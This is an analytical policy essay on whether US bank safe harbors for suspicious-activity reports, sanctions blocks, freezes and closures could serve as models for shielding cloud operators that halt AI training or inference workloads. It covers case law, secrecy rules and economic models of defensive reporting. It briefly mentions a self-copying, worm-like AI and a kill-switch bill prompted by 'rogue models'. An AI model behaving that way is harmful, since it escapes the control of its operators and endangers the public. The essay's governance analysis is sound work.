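# Bank reporting shields and asset freezes as models for halting AI workloads

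## What banks are asked to do, and what a cloud operator would be asked to do

A cloud operator runs data centers and rents their computing capacity to others. Developers of advanced AI often train and run their models on rented machines, so an operator may have reason to suspect that a customer's system is dangerous and be able to switch it off. If the operator halts work that is harmless, the customer can sue for breach of contract and lost business. Letting dangerous work continue exposes the public to harm, and the operator may then face lawsuits from the people harmed or penalties from the government.

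US banks have faced a similar choice for decades, and Congress has written rules for parts of it. Under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the main law against money laundering, a bank must report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial intelligence unit. Under sanctions law, it must freeze the property of people and companies listed by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Each duty comes with a safe harbor, or shield, a statutory rule that protects the firm from liability for a defined act.

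*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) applied the comparison to AI. It proposed that compute providers (cloud operators, and firms that run large data centers for their own use) keep records on their largest AI customers, verify what those customers do, and restrict access for the ones that break the rules. The proposal was partly modeled on the identity checks that banks already perform, and the paper noted that far fewer compute providers can host frontier AI than there are banks. Its US case study relied on Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, but the proposal does not depend on that order. More important is which of a bank's duties a legislature would copy, because banks do four different things to suspicious customers and US law protects banks more for some of these than for others.

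### Reporting, blocking, freezing and closing

Reporting a customer means sending FinCEN a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank decides whether to file. It has 30 calendar days to do so after determining that the activity is suspicious, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a chapter of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council's manual for US bank examiners. The account keeps working, so there is nothing to undo. The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) shields the bank from civil suits over the disclosure.

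Blocking is the sanctions duty to hold a listed person's property so that nobody can use or move it without a license. The government chooses the target by putting a name on a list, and the bank has to recognize it. FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, the sanctions chapter of the same manual, advises banks to check funds transfers against the lists before executing them, so a block takes effect at once. The customer still owns the money, which sits in a separate interest-bearing account until OFAC removes the name, the government ends the sanctions program, or OFAC licenses a release. The shield comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions programs. Its *Presidential authorities* section in the U.S. Code protects anyone who acts in good faith in reliance on the statute or on an order under it. The same section lets the President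 block property while an investigation is pending, a power Congress added in 2001. Suspicion can therefore be enough for a block, but only if the suspicion is the government's and the property involves a foreign interest.

In a freeze on suspicion, a bank decides on its own, without a listing or an order, to stop a customer from using an account. The bank can impose or lift the freeze within minutes, but lifting it does not undo a missed payroll or a lost house purchase. No general federal shield seems to cover these freezes. The best evidence is that the American Bankers Association has called on Congress to consider giving banks clear authority and a safe harbor to delay or hold transactions. A June 2026 House bill, the STOP Payments Fraud Act, would provide part of that. Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as a safe harbor for banks that delay the availability of suspicious funds. Current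 federal rules instead require banks to release deposits on a schedule that can be shorter than a fraud investigation.

Customers do sue over freezes, and a bank may have to defend its reasons in court. In *Scott v. NCNB Bank Corp* (Florida District Court of Appeal, 1994), a customer argued that her bank had no justification for freezing her separate account. The trial judge ruled for the bank without a trial, but the appeals court partly reversed that ruling because the two sides still disagreed about facts that mattered to her claim. The dispute also involved a setoff, in which a bank takes money from an account to cover a debt, so the case is an imperfect guide to freezes over suspected crime.

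Closing an account ends the relationship. The bank decides by its own standards, and how quickly it can act depends largely on how much notice it owes the customer. A bank can agree to take a former customer back, but closure has no built-in process for reversal, whereas blocked property can be released through licenses or delisting. The English law firm Collyer Bristow advises that a customer who receives adequate notice may have little recourse. In the United States, the nearest statutory protection is a 2021 provision of the U.S. Code for banks that keep an account open at a law enforcement agency's written request. It protects the bank only from liability and supervisory action under the BSA, ends on the date in the request, and does not cover closures or freezes.

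Cloud operators would be asked to halt a workload quickly on their own suspicion. The closest thing banks do is freeze assets on suspicion, and they have no general federal shield for that. The law protects banks when they report suspicions and when they comply with the government's list. These protections don't by themselves show that cloud operators could be shielded for halting workloads on suspicion.

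### One payment, from alert to report

To see the gap, suppose a café that normally takes in a few thousand dollars a week receives a $40,000 wire from a company abroad, and the owner asks the bank to send most of it to a third country the same afternoon.

The bank first runs the names through its sanctions software. This is an identity trigger, meaning that the duty to act depends on who the customer or counterparty is. The check still takes some judgment, because listed people use aliases and variant spellings, and staff must separate true matches from false ones. If a name matches, the bank blocks the money. In this example none does, and no other sanctions rule forbids the payment, so the wire goes out.

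A separate system compares the payment with fixed rules, the account's history or similar businesses, and flags the wire that night or in a later periodic review. This is a conduct trigger, meaning that the duty arises from what the customer appears to be doing. The flag does not start the 30-day clock. An analyst first looks for an innocent explanation, and FFIEC lists several common ones, such as an inheritance, a gift or the sale of a property. If one of them fits, the bank does not file a report. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) notes that FinCEN has encouraged banks to record why they did not report, but does not require it, and that a short statement is usually enough.

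If nothing explains the wire, the case goes to an employee or committee with authority to decide whether to report it. The bank must report a payment of at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect, for example, that the payment has no apparent lawful purpose or is not of a kind normally expected from that customer. It does not have to establish that any crime took place. The bank has 30 days to file the report with FinCEN, and it may not tell the café owner that it has done so.

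By this point the $40,000 may have been gone for weeks. The reporting duty did not require the bank to hold it. In an emergency the bank must also call law enforcement, usually the local office of the FBI or of the tax authority's criminal investigators, but this only passes on information faster.

Taking control of money is a separate step, and police generally go to a court for it. In *Lopez v. First Union National Bank of Florida*, a 1997 appeals case summarized by Quimbee, the bank gave federal agents access to the contents of a customer's electronic transfers on verbal instructions, and law enforcement later obtained a warrant to seize the accounts. Police may also prefer that the bank leave an account alone so that they can watch it. The bank may keep the customer, and October 2025 guidance from the Federal Reserve and other agencies clarified that a filing does not oblige it to review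 that customer separately afterwards.

A cloud operator with only a duty to report would be in the bank's position, and the workload would keep running after the government learned of it.

### What it means to halt a workload

A workload is a job that a customer runs on rented computers. The two most important kinds for AI are training, the long computation that produces a model, and inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. Training the largest models occupies many thousands of specialized chips. Inference requests may come from the customer's own staff or from millions of outside users.

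Halting a training run means stopping its processes or withdrawing the customer's access to the chips. Developers usually save copies of a partly trained model at intervals, so a run can resume from the last copy if the operator has kept the storage intact. The customer still loses the work done since that copy and the time the chips were idle. Halting inference cuts off everyone who relies on the model, including people who don't deal with the operator directly, and doesn't affect copies of the model on other firms' machines. Lifting a suspension, meaning a halt that the operator intends to be reversible, therefore restores less than releasing blocked funds does, since blocked funds earn interest but a suspended service can't recover the days it was offline.

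Heim and colleagues use "enforcement" to cover quite different acts, including refusing computing power to a developer that lacks a required license and disabling a system whose behavior is uncontrollable. Their example of such a system is an AI that acts like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. A license check resembles the identity trigger in sanctions law, because the operator only has to look up the customer's status. Shutting down a worm requires the operator to judge conduct, and 30 days would be far too long for that. The operator can probably tell training from inference and measure the computing used, but it cannot examine finer details without access to the customer's code and data, which it would often lack.

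### Two errors, and who can make a firm pay for them

Any firm in this position can mistakenly stop or report something harmless, or miss something harmful. How it behaves depends on the consequences it faces for each mistake, which can come from the customer, a third party, or the government.

In the 2004 federal case *Whitney National Bank v. Karam*, customers sued a bank for defamation because they believed it had wrongly reported them for illegal lending. According to FinCEN's *Federal Court Reaffirms Protections For Financial Institutions Filing Suspicious Activity Reports*, the court joined most courts in treating the reporting shield as unqualified, while a minority have required banks to report in good faith. *Gregory v. Bank One, Corp. Inc* (2002), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, quotes the appeals court in *Lopez* as saying that a disclosure is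 protected even if no violation of law occurred.

Third parties sue over the second mistake, failing to stop harmful activity. Laws allowing such suits over AI are mostly still drafts. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has published a model bill that would let people harmed by frontier AI sue its developers under strict liability, which applies whether or not the firm was careless. The bill does not cover cloud operators, but extending it to them would give them a strong reason to halt doubtful workloads early.

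The government can penalize either mistake. Rust (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, recalls that in January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, to pay $175 million in relief to harmed consumers, after finding that it had failed to investigate unauthorized transactions properly and had inadequate systems for detecting fraud. But Schuster (2026) testified to a House committee that the risk of action by supervisors, including under the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, is one of the things that can discourage banks from intervening.

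The AI Kill Switch Act, now before Congress, would fine companies up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Faegre Drinker's *"AI Kill Switch Act" Proposed in Response to Hacks by Rogue Models* (2026). TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* notes that the bill targets the largest AI developers. A separate package from Senator Mark Warner, also before Congress, would put the data centers behind frontier models under mandatory federal oversight, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

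A firm expects to pay *H* if it misses a harmful workload and *C* if it stops a harmless one. If *p* is the probability that a workload is harmful, a firm that counts only its own costs will stop it when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is above *C*/(*C* + *H*). With invented figures of $9 million for *H* and $1 million for *C*, that threshold is 10 percent. If a shield removes the customer's lawsuit and leaves only $100,000 in lost business, the threshold falls to about 1 percent. If instead nobody can make the firm pay for a miss, *H* is zero and the firm has no financial reason to stop anything.

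A shield thus changes how often firms act as well as how safe they are when they do. For SARs, *C* is close to the cost of the paperwork, since the customer can neither win a suit nor learn of the report. A customer whose workload is halted notices immediately and can move to a competitor, so cloud operators would still show some restraint even with a complete shield. The experience of banks is only indirect evidence of how much.

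### What to ask of each rule

The same questions apply to a bank report, a sanctions block, a mass freeze ordered in an emergency and a government order to shut down a model. The first question is what triggers the firm's duty to act. When the government supplies a list of names, it chooses the targets and the firm's task is narrow. A duty triggered by conduct leaves the firm to judge whether the conduct qualifies, usually with partial information and little time.

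A shield's reach depends on which acts it covers, whose claims it blocks, and whether it still applies after an honest mistake or a careless one. A shield against customers' claims does not necessarily protect against a regulator, and one that covers telling the government about a workload may not cover halting it.

A steep rise in reports or stops after the rule takes effect may mean that firms are catching more wrongdoing, or that they have found it cheaper to act on everything. Telling these apart requires some measure of how many reports proved useful, or how many of the people stopped had done nothing wrong.

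Finally, the firm bears part of the cost, through spending on staff and software and through lost business. Customers who did nothing wrong can bear the rest, and a shield may prevent them from suing to recover their losses.

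## The US shield for reporting suspicious customers

Section 5318(g)(3)(A) of title 31 of the U.S. Code protects a financial institution and its directors, officers, employees and agents when they report customers. The protection covers both an employee who makes a disclosure and a manager who tells someone else to make it.

The shield covers three kinds of disclosure: voluntary disclosures to a government agency of "any possible violation of law or regulation," reports that the Treasury requires under the same subsection (usually SARs), and disclosures under "any other authority." In *Lopez v. First Union National Bank of Florida*, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, read that last phrase to require a statute, regulation, court order or other source of law that authorizes the disclosure, so an agent's spoken instructions did not count.

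If a disclosure qualifies, no private person can hold the bank liable for it under federal, state or local law, or under a contract. A promise of confidentiality in an account agreement therefore doesn't make the bank liable, even if the agreement sends disputes to arbitration. Governments can still bring civil and criminal enforcement actions against the bank under the next subparagraph of the U.S. Code (2013). It is less clear whether the shield blocks claims under the US Constitution, since the provision mentions state constitutions but not the federal one. This may rarely matter, because people normally bring such claims against government officers rather than banks, as the First Circuit, the appeals court for Puerto Rico and part of New England, noted in *Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico* (2003).

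The bank is also not liable for failing to tell the customer about the disclosure. It needs this protection because another part of the subsection forbids it to tell the customer. In *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Inc. v. Green* (1996), a federal court in Florida found that a brokerage was immune for its initial disclosure about an account and had followed the law by keeping that disclosure secret. The court halted the customer's arbitration against the firm, first temporarily and then permanently.

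### Why Congress passed it

Banks were sending criminal referrals to the authorities before 1992, and they already had some protection. Under common law, a person who reports a suspected crime has a defense against a defamation suit, but often only if the report was honest and had a reasonable basis. The Right to Financial Privacy Act also let a bank alert the government, but the bank could share only identifying details and the nature of the suspected activity. A customer could still sue a bank that handed over the customer's financial records. Justice Department lawyers defending a Texas bank in a privacy suit argued that banks would file fewer referrals if doing so exposed them to liability, according to American Banker's *Texas Bank Suit Is Battle of Disclosure vs. Privacy*.

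The Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act of 1992 gave the Treasury the power to require reports of suspicious transactions and put the shield in the same subsection. The congressman who wrote the shield described it as "the broadest possible exemption from civil liability" for such reports. The Treasury did not issue its reporting rules until February 1996, so for more than three years banks relied mainly on the protection for voluntary disclosures and on older rules from their own regulators.

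In the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, Congress revised the sentence. It added contracts and arbitration agreements to what the shield overrides, and it extended protection to people who require someone else to make a disclosure. It also protected voluntary disclosures only if they go to a government agency, so the shield does not cover a bank that takes its suspicions to a newspaper or to the customer's business partners. This condition arguably narrowed the text, since the 1992 version had not named a recipient, although the House report described the change as technical and clarifying.

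### The dispute over good faith

Nothing in the sentence requires a bank to believe its own report. A minority of courts have nevertheless read a good-faith requirement into it.

*Lopez* is the main decision in favor of a good-faith requirement. Patricia Lopez sued First Union for allegedly giving federal agents access to her wire transfers, twice in 1993 on spoken instructions alone and once in 1994 under a seizure warrant. The government eventually took the account's balance of about $271,000 and returned roughly $162,500 of it. The Eleventh Circuit held that the warrant protected the bank for the 1994 disclosure but let her sue over the two earlier ones. The court reasoned that a bank disclosing a possible violation is immune if it has a "good faith suspicion" that someone may have broken the law, and nothing in the complaint suggested that First Union had suspected anything.

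The court decided a second case in the same opinion. BankAtlantic told federal agents about unusual amounts and movements of money, then gave them details of about 1,100 accounts. Agents seized the accounts and later released between 400 and 600 of them because they had no connection with money laundering. The Eleventh Circuit ruled that the bank needed a good-faith basis for linking the accounts it disclosed to the suspicious activity. Otherwise a bank that suspected one customer could hand over the records of every customer. Both rulings came at the start of the litigation, when a court has to accept the customer's version of events, so neither established that a bank had acted badly.

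Bank regulators rejected this reading. FDIC's *FIL-36-98* (1998), a letter responding to the two cases, said that Congress had provided "complete immunity" in 1992. Another appeals court, the Second Circuit, agreed in *Lee v. Bankers Trust Co* (1999). Managing director Let W. Lee had asked two employees whether the bank could keep money from old unclaimed accounts instead of turning it over to the state. One of them later claimed that Lee had told him to move money owed to the state. Lee denied it, resigned, and sued the bank for defaming him in a SAR that he believed it had filed. The court held that the statute creates "an unqualified privilege" and dismissed the claim.

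The First Circuit took the same side in *Stoutt*, with support from the Federal Reserve Board. Palmer Stoutt had arranged to lease $10 million of Treasury bills from a broker as collateral for a loan. To pay the broker's $300,000 deposit, he put a check drawn on a Citibank account into an account at Banco Popular and transferred the money out before the check cleared. The Citibank account could not cover the check, and the lease turned out to be a fraud against Stoutt. Banco Popular told the FBI that it suspected check kiting, which means knowingly writing checks against an account without enough money in it. A grand jury indicted Stoutt, but prosecutors later dropped the charges, and he sued for malicious prosecution, unlawful arrest and defamation.

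The court ruled for the bank without deciding whether its report had been careless or malicious. It also protected bank employees' answers to the FBI's later questions, reasoning that these were like footnotes to the original report. But the case was easy because Stoutt admitted that he had known the Citibank account was short, so the bank had reported something that could have been a crime.

A Louisiana case had much worse facts for the bank. Joe Doughty ran a division of Progressive Bank. According to his complaint, chief executive George Cummings had the bank advance more than $523,000 against a customer's invoices, most of which turned out to be duplicates or unsupported. An insurance agent told Cummings that the bank could recover the loss only by linking it to an employee's dishonesty. Cummings then accused Doughty of colluding in fraud, and the bank reported the accusation to federal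 authorities. Doughty was under federal indictment for almost two years before the case against him was dismissed.

In *Doughty v. Cummings*, Judge Drew (2009) ruled that the shield did not apply to these allegations because, if they were true, the bank was "merely seeking financial benefit" rather than reporting a possible violation. Doughty's defamation claims came too late, but his claim for malicious prosecution could go ahead. The ruling followed a similar argument from the Arkansas Supreme Court in 2003. A bank that knows no crime took place isn't disclosing a "possible" one, so a judge can deny it the shield without adding a good-faith condition to the statute.

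Other courts have since rejected this argument or limited it to the facts of the original case. Judge Windhorst (2015), writing for a different Louisiana appeals court in *Marino v. Gulf Coast Bank & Trust Co*, found immunity for disclosures made in bad faith as well as good faith. A bank employee had allegedly told a sheriff's office that a safe deposit box belonged to a suspect's business, when it belonged to the suspect and his parents. Officers used that statement to get a warrant and took $127,730 from the box. The parents could not recover from the bank.

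The First Circuit went further in *AER Advisors v. Fidelity* (2019). AER claimed that the brokerage Fidelity had falsely implicated it in a SAR, setting off several state and federal investigations. Its lawyers asked what would happen if a SAR accused their clients of killing Abraham Lincoln in 2012. The court answered that immunity would apply even to an "objectively impossible" violation, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's blog, Money Laundering News. The court doubted that the government would investigate such an accusation. The case had moved from Florida to Massachusetts, and AER had argued for applying the Eleventh Circuit's more favorable law. A bank's protection when it files a dishonest report may therefore depend on where the customer sues.

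The case for absolute protection rests first on the text and its history. An earlier Senate draft required good faith, but the final version did not. Congress has included that condition elsewhere. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection from liability for reports* describes a nearly identical shield for certain housing-finance institutions that covers only reports made "in good faith." The second argument is practical. Good faith depends on what someone believed, which judges can rarely decide without a trial. An honest bank would eventually win but might spend years and a great deal of money doing so, and banks that expected this might not report their suspicions.

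The best argument for a condition is that it would place little burden on honest banks and would help the people with the strongest claims. Few banks report customers they know to be innocent, so denying protection to those few need not discourage the rest from reporting. Without the condition, someone in Doughty's position has no civil remedy against the bank even if he can prove that his accuser lied. Supporters of absolute immunity reply that the government screens reports before acting on them and can prosecute a bank for a deliberately false one. The screening is not very reassuring, since Doughty and Stoutt were both indicted before their cases collapsed. Prosecution depends on prosecutors being willing to pursue a bank that came to them with information.

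The statute's wording favors the courts that found absolute immunity. The policy question is closer, and the First Circuit itself called the balance equivocal. A legislature writing a new shield could choose a middle course, such as immunity unless the customer presents strong evidence at the outset that the firm knew its report was false.

### Whether the shield covers a freeze or a closure

The shield protects a bank from liability "for such disclosure" and for not giving notice of it. It does not mention freezing or closing an account. A customer who sues over a freeze is complaining that the bank would not release her money, and she would have the same complaint if the bank had never reported her.

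The closest ruling is the *Gregory v. Bank One* decision from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana. Melissa Gregory was a bank teller accused by the bank of stealing $3,000 missing from her drawer. The bank moved her to other work and then put her on unpaid leave, and a supervisor promised to reinstate her if she cleared her name. The bank also reported her to the local police, which led to her arrest. The state dropped the charge in 1999, but the bank fired her anyway. The magistrate judge separated her claims by what had caused the harm. The shield could defeat claims for harm from the report to the police, but it would not cover her dismissal, the broken promise to reinstate her, or accusations the bank had made to the public.

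A freeze seems similar to the dismissal, since both are actions the bank itself takes because of the same suspicion. But *Gregory* is limited authority for this, because it concerned an employee, and the judge was deciding a motion about confidential documents and left final rulings on the claims to a colleague.

The decisions that favor banks mostly involve harm that the authorities caused after receiving a report. The sheriff's office in *Marino* searched the safe deposit box, and prosecutors brought the charges against Stoutt. In another case, which the law firm Riker Danzig summarizes, customers claimed that items had disappeared from their safe deposit boxes during searches prompted by a bank's suspicions. The court dismissed their negligence and contract claims. The shield can therefore cover serious losses that follow from a report, as long as the customer is suing over the report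 itself.

No court appears to have held that section 5318(g)(3) protects a bank's own decision to freeze or close an account, though no appeals court seems to have directly rejected the idea. A bank could cite *Stoutt* to argue that a freeze imposed while it was alerting the police was part of the disclosure, like the answers to the FBI's questions in that case. But unlike those answers, a freeze gives investigators no further information. *Lopez* doesn't help the bank much either, because the warrant in that case directed the bank to freeze the account, so it wasn't acting on its own suspicion.

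Banks tend to rely on their contracts for this protection. The Eleventh Circuit (2025) described an agreement that limited Truist's liability and let the bank freeze an account if it believed in good faith that the customer's actions might cause it a loss. Such a clause is weaker than the statutory shield because the customer can dispute whether the bank met the clause's conditions, including good faith, and because the clause generally does not bind people who never signed the agreement.

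Reenacting section 5318(g)(3) with "cloud operator" in place of "financial institution" would leave an operator open to a customer's suit for halting a workload.

### How secrecy affects a lawsuit

Besides the ban on telling the customer, regulations forbid a bank to reveal a SAR, or even whether one exists, to almost anyone outside the government. A national bank that receives a subpoena for a SAR must refuse it and notify its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which can intervene if necessary. The rule is meant to keep suspects from learning that the authorities are interested in them. Courts have enforced it strictly, and a bank cannot waive it.

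A customer who has been falsely reported therefore has trouble even starting a case. She usually does not know whether a report exists or what it contains, and she cannot get it through the normal exchange of evidence. In *Lee*, the Second Circuit found it "a mystery" how Lee could know that his former employer had filed a report.

Secrecy also causes problems for banks. Bank One wanted to rely on the shield against Gregory but thought that raising the defense might reveal whether it had filed a SAR. With the regulator's advice, it asked the court to review the material privately. The magistrate judge first agreed, then decided that he had no power to allow even a sealed disclosure and sent the documents back. Under his solution, the bank could claim immunity from any damages caused by a protected report without admitting or denying that it had made one. The bank in *Marino* similarly asked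 for judgment on the facts as the customers alleged them and expressly declined to confirm that it had spoken to the police.

The secrecy rule works well under absolute immunity, because the contents of the report don't affect the result. If immunity required good faith, the bank would have to prove that it believed a report it could not show to the court. The Second Circuit thought that Congress could not have intended to put banks in that position, and this may be the strongest practical argument for its reading. But the difficulty arises partly because the secrecy rule is so strict. A statute that let a judge examine the report in private would remove much of it.

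A bank justifying a freeze in court can use ordinary business records, such as account statements and wire instructions, because secrecy covers the SAR and its contents but not the underlying documents. But the bank cannot tell the jury that it was worried enough to report the customer, and the customer cannot show that the bank never filed a report. Fidelity argued more broadly in *AER* that a firm should not have to defend itself while the law keeps it from using its best evidence. The First Circuit left that question open. It could come up again when fraud victims sue the fraudster's bank, since what the bank suspected and when may be central to their case.

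### Sharing information and keeping accounts open

Two other provisions protect banks for acts related to reporting. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions share information with each other about people they suspect of money laundering or terrorist activity. Sharing is voluntary, but a bank must first notify FinCEN and take reasonable steps to check that the other institution has done the same. It must also keep the information secure. If it follows these rules, customers cannot sue it for sharing the information or for not telling them. The banks may discuss the underlying transactions, but they may not share a SAR or reveal that one exists.

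If a customer moves money through four banks, each sees only part of the pattern unless they share information. The regulations allow a bank to use what it learns from the others when deciding whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction. But the liability protection covers only the sharing, so a bank that closes an account because of another bank's warning would still have to defend the closure under its contract with the customer.

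Section 5333 of title 31, a 2021 provision, protects a bank that keeps an account open at a law enforcement agency's request. Without it, the bank might fear that its regulator would blame it for keeping a customer it has reason to distrust. A parallel section, the U.S. Code's *Safe harbor with respect to keep open directives*, requires a federal agency to notify FinCEN before sending the bank a written request, while state, local and tribal agencies need FinCEN's agreement. The requesting agency must also send FinCEN a copy of the request and tell FinCEN within two business days whether the bank complied. The bank must continue to file SARs on the account.

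The written request and the end date record what the government asked for and how long the protection lasted. First Union had no such record when it acted on agents' spoken instructions in 1993.

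## Why banks file too many reports

Even when customers cannot sue a bank for reporting them, the bank still has to decide which ones to report. Filing a SAR takes staff time, but failing to report a customer who turns out to be a criminal can bring a large penalty. A bank reports defensively when it files mainly to avoid that penalty, without thinking the report is useful.

### The filing threshold

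The calculation resembles the one for stopping a workload, but it separates the cost of the paperwork, which the bank always pays, from damages, which it would owe only to an innocent customer. Let *p* be the chance that the customer is guilty, *c* the cost of filing, *F* the penalty for a missed report and *L* the damages owed to an innocent customer. A bank that stays silent expects to lose *pF*. A bank that files pays *c* and expects to pay another (1 − *p*)*L* in damages. Filing is cheaper when

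*pF* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*L*

Adding *pL* to both sides and dividing by *F* + *L* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*c* + *L*) / (*F* + *L*)

Suppose, for illustration, that filing costs $100, the penalty is $500,000 and damages (*L*) are $50,000. The threshold is $50,100 divided by $550,000, or about 9 percent. A full shield sets *L* to zero, which lowers the threshold to $100 divided by $500,000, or 0.02 percent, so the bank would report a customer with a one-in-5,000 chance of being guilty.

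Varying the penalty as well helps to separate its effect from the shield's. The figures below are also invented, and filing costs $100 throughout.

| Penalty for a missed report | Threshold if innocent customers collect $50,000 | Threshold with a full shield |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 9% | 0.02% |
| $50,000 | 50% | 0.2% |
| $5,000 | 91% | 2% |
| None | Bank never files | Bank never files |

A shield alone can't produce defensive reporting. The penalty gives the bank a reason to file, and the shield lowers the level of suspicion at which filing is worthwhile. Once the shield is complete, lowering the penalty does little to make the bank more selective. Cutting the penalty by 90 percent, from $500,000 to $50,000, only raises the threshold for filing to 0.2 percent.

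These figures probably overstate the shield's effect. *L* is an average over all the innocent customers a bank might report, and few of them would collect $50,000 even if Congress repealed the shield. The common law already gave honest reports some protection, and the secrecy rules keep most customers from learning that a report exists. If only one innocent customer in 100 could win $50,000, *L* would be $500 and the threshold would be about 0.12 percent without any shield. Secrecy and the common law would then account for most of the fall from 9 percent.

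The penalty is an average too, and it is hard to estimate because regulators don't set a fixed fine for each missed report. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists only three civil penalties for the year, but they came to more than $1.3 billion. A compliance officer has to guess how much one missed report might add to a rare and enormous fine. If the guess is too high, the bank only has to do some extra paperwork.

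Estimates of the time needed to file a report differ widely. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, estimated that they spend 21.41 hours on each report, while FinCEN's figure is 1.98 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. At a hypothetical wage of $50 an hour, the banks' figure would make *c* about $1,070. With a full shield and a $500,000 penalty, the threshold would still be only about 0.2 percent.

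Banks have complained about these incentives for years. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, a 2018 statement to the Senate banking committee, Baer asked senators to imagine a police force whose officers were most likely to lose their jobs over tickets they hadn't written and arrests they hadn't made. Those officers would presumably write a lot of tickets, just as banks file a lot of reports.

### How more reports can carry less information

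Weak reports do harm even though the government can ignore them, because investigators have limited time and a bank that reports nearly everyone doesn't help them decide where to look. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models this problem formally and is named after the fable in which a boy's false alarms make his real one useless.

In the model, a bank handles a single payment that is probably legitimate but may be money laundering. The bank spends money to monitor the payment and receives a signal, high or low, that is right more often than not. It then decides whether to report the payment. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and chooses how much effort to put into investigating. More effort gives it a better chance of finding out the truth. If the government prosecutes the payment as laundering and the bank did not report it, the government fines the bank.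 It never fines the bank for reporting a legitimate payment.

Takáts assumes that a short report can't convey everything the bank knows, so the government can't tell a strong suspicion from a weak one. He also assumes that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew. The fine therefore depends on how the case turned out, and a bank that made a reasonable judgment pays the same as a careless one.

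Suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments, of which 100 are laundering, and its signal is right 80 percent of the time. (These numbers are invented; the method is Takáts's.) The signal is high for 80 of the laundered payments and 180 of the 900 legitimate ones. If the bank reports only those 260, about 31 percent of its reports are correct, about three times the 10 percent expected from investigating at random. Of the 740 payments with a low signal, 20 are laundering, or 2.7 percent.

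The bank's decision to report depends on the penalty it expects for each laundered payment it fails to report, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the government uncovers the laundering. If filing costs $100 and monitoring is free, the bank reports nothing when that expected penalty is below about $325. Between $325 and $3,700, it reports the payments with a high signal. Above $3,700, it also reports those with a low signal, because 2.7 percent of the penalty is more than the cost of filing. The government then receives 1,000 reports, 10 percent of them correct, and knows no more than if it had received none.

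Takáts first proposes lowering fines until banks report only what looks suspicious. This departs from the economist Gary Becker's argument for severe punishment, which concerned people deciding whether to commit crimes. Banks in Takáts's model are honest informants, and excessive fines lead them to report transactions that don't look suspicious.

His second remedy is a fee for each report. Suppose the expected penalty is $10,000. The bank then risks about $270 by not reporting a payment with a low signal and about $3,080 by not reporting one with a high signal. A $500 fee raises the cost of filing to $600, so only payments with a high signal are worth reporting. The fee also charges the bank for making other reports less valuable. Takáts thought the fee might be needed because the government wants the bank both to monitor carefully and to report selectively, and a fine alone may not produce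 the right amount of each.

He also concluded that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates serious crimes harder, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught, and a smaller fine is enough to deter it. By this reasoning, the higher penalties that followed the USA PATRIOT Act were an understandable mistake. The result depends on the government investigating payments that no bank reported. If it lacks the people or information to do that, more harm doesn't make a missed report any riskier for the bank.

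The model has no customer lawsuits, so *L* is zero. It shows what happens as penalties rise when banks are fully shielded from lawsuits, but it can't measure the effect of the shield itself. The reporting fee would replace some of the restraint that lawsuits might otherwise provide, but the bank would pay it on accurate reports as well as mistaken ones.

Takáts compared the model with the US record up to the mid-2000s. Fines had grown, with Riggs Bank fined $25 million and AmSouth $50 million, and banks were filing more reports. Prosecutions for money laundering had fallen, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. Regulators had begun to complain of defensive filing, and a false report about Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, had been widely publicized. This fits the model, but it is weak evidence because prosecutors' priorities also changed after the attacks of September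 2001, which alone could have reduced the number of laundering cases.

### How many reports there are, and who uses them

FinCEN received over 2.1 million SARs in 2018, according to ABA Banking Journal (2019). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) puts the total for calendar 2025 at more than 4.1 million, of which banks and credit unions filed about 2.19 million. FinCEN's annual review gives higher totals: 4.3 million in fiscal 2022, 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025. Both series show steady growth, but they probably count filings differently, because the fiscal year's earlier start in October is unlikely to explain a gap of about 700,000 reports.

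The shield can't easily explain that growth, because Congress does not appear to have changed its wording since 2001. The shield may keep the number of reports high every year, but something else must be increasing it. Heavier penalties are one possible cause, and growth in fraud, digital payments and automated monitoring would also increase the number.

Banks file some reports only because a rule requires them. Cannabis is illegal under federal law, so banks file SARs on state-licensed cannabis businesses even when they have noticed nothing else wrong. According to the Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), roughly 80 percent of cannabis SARs are of this kind. Lower penalties for missing suspicious activity would not eliminate these reports.

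The Bank Policy Institute found that about 4 percent of the more than 640,000 SARs filed in 2017 by the banks it studied led to any follow-up from law enforcement. This is the number banks cite most often. It comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a study the institute began in 2018 to learn whether the resources banks spend on compliance were helping law enforcement. The institute lobbies for lighter reporting duties. Banks can also count only the follow-up they hear about, so the 4 percent would leave out reports that investigators read without contacting the bank.

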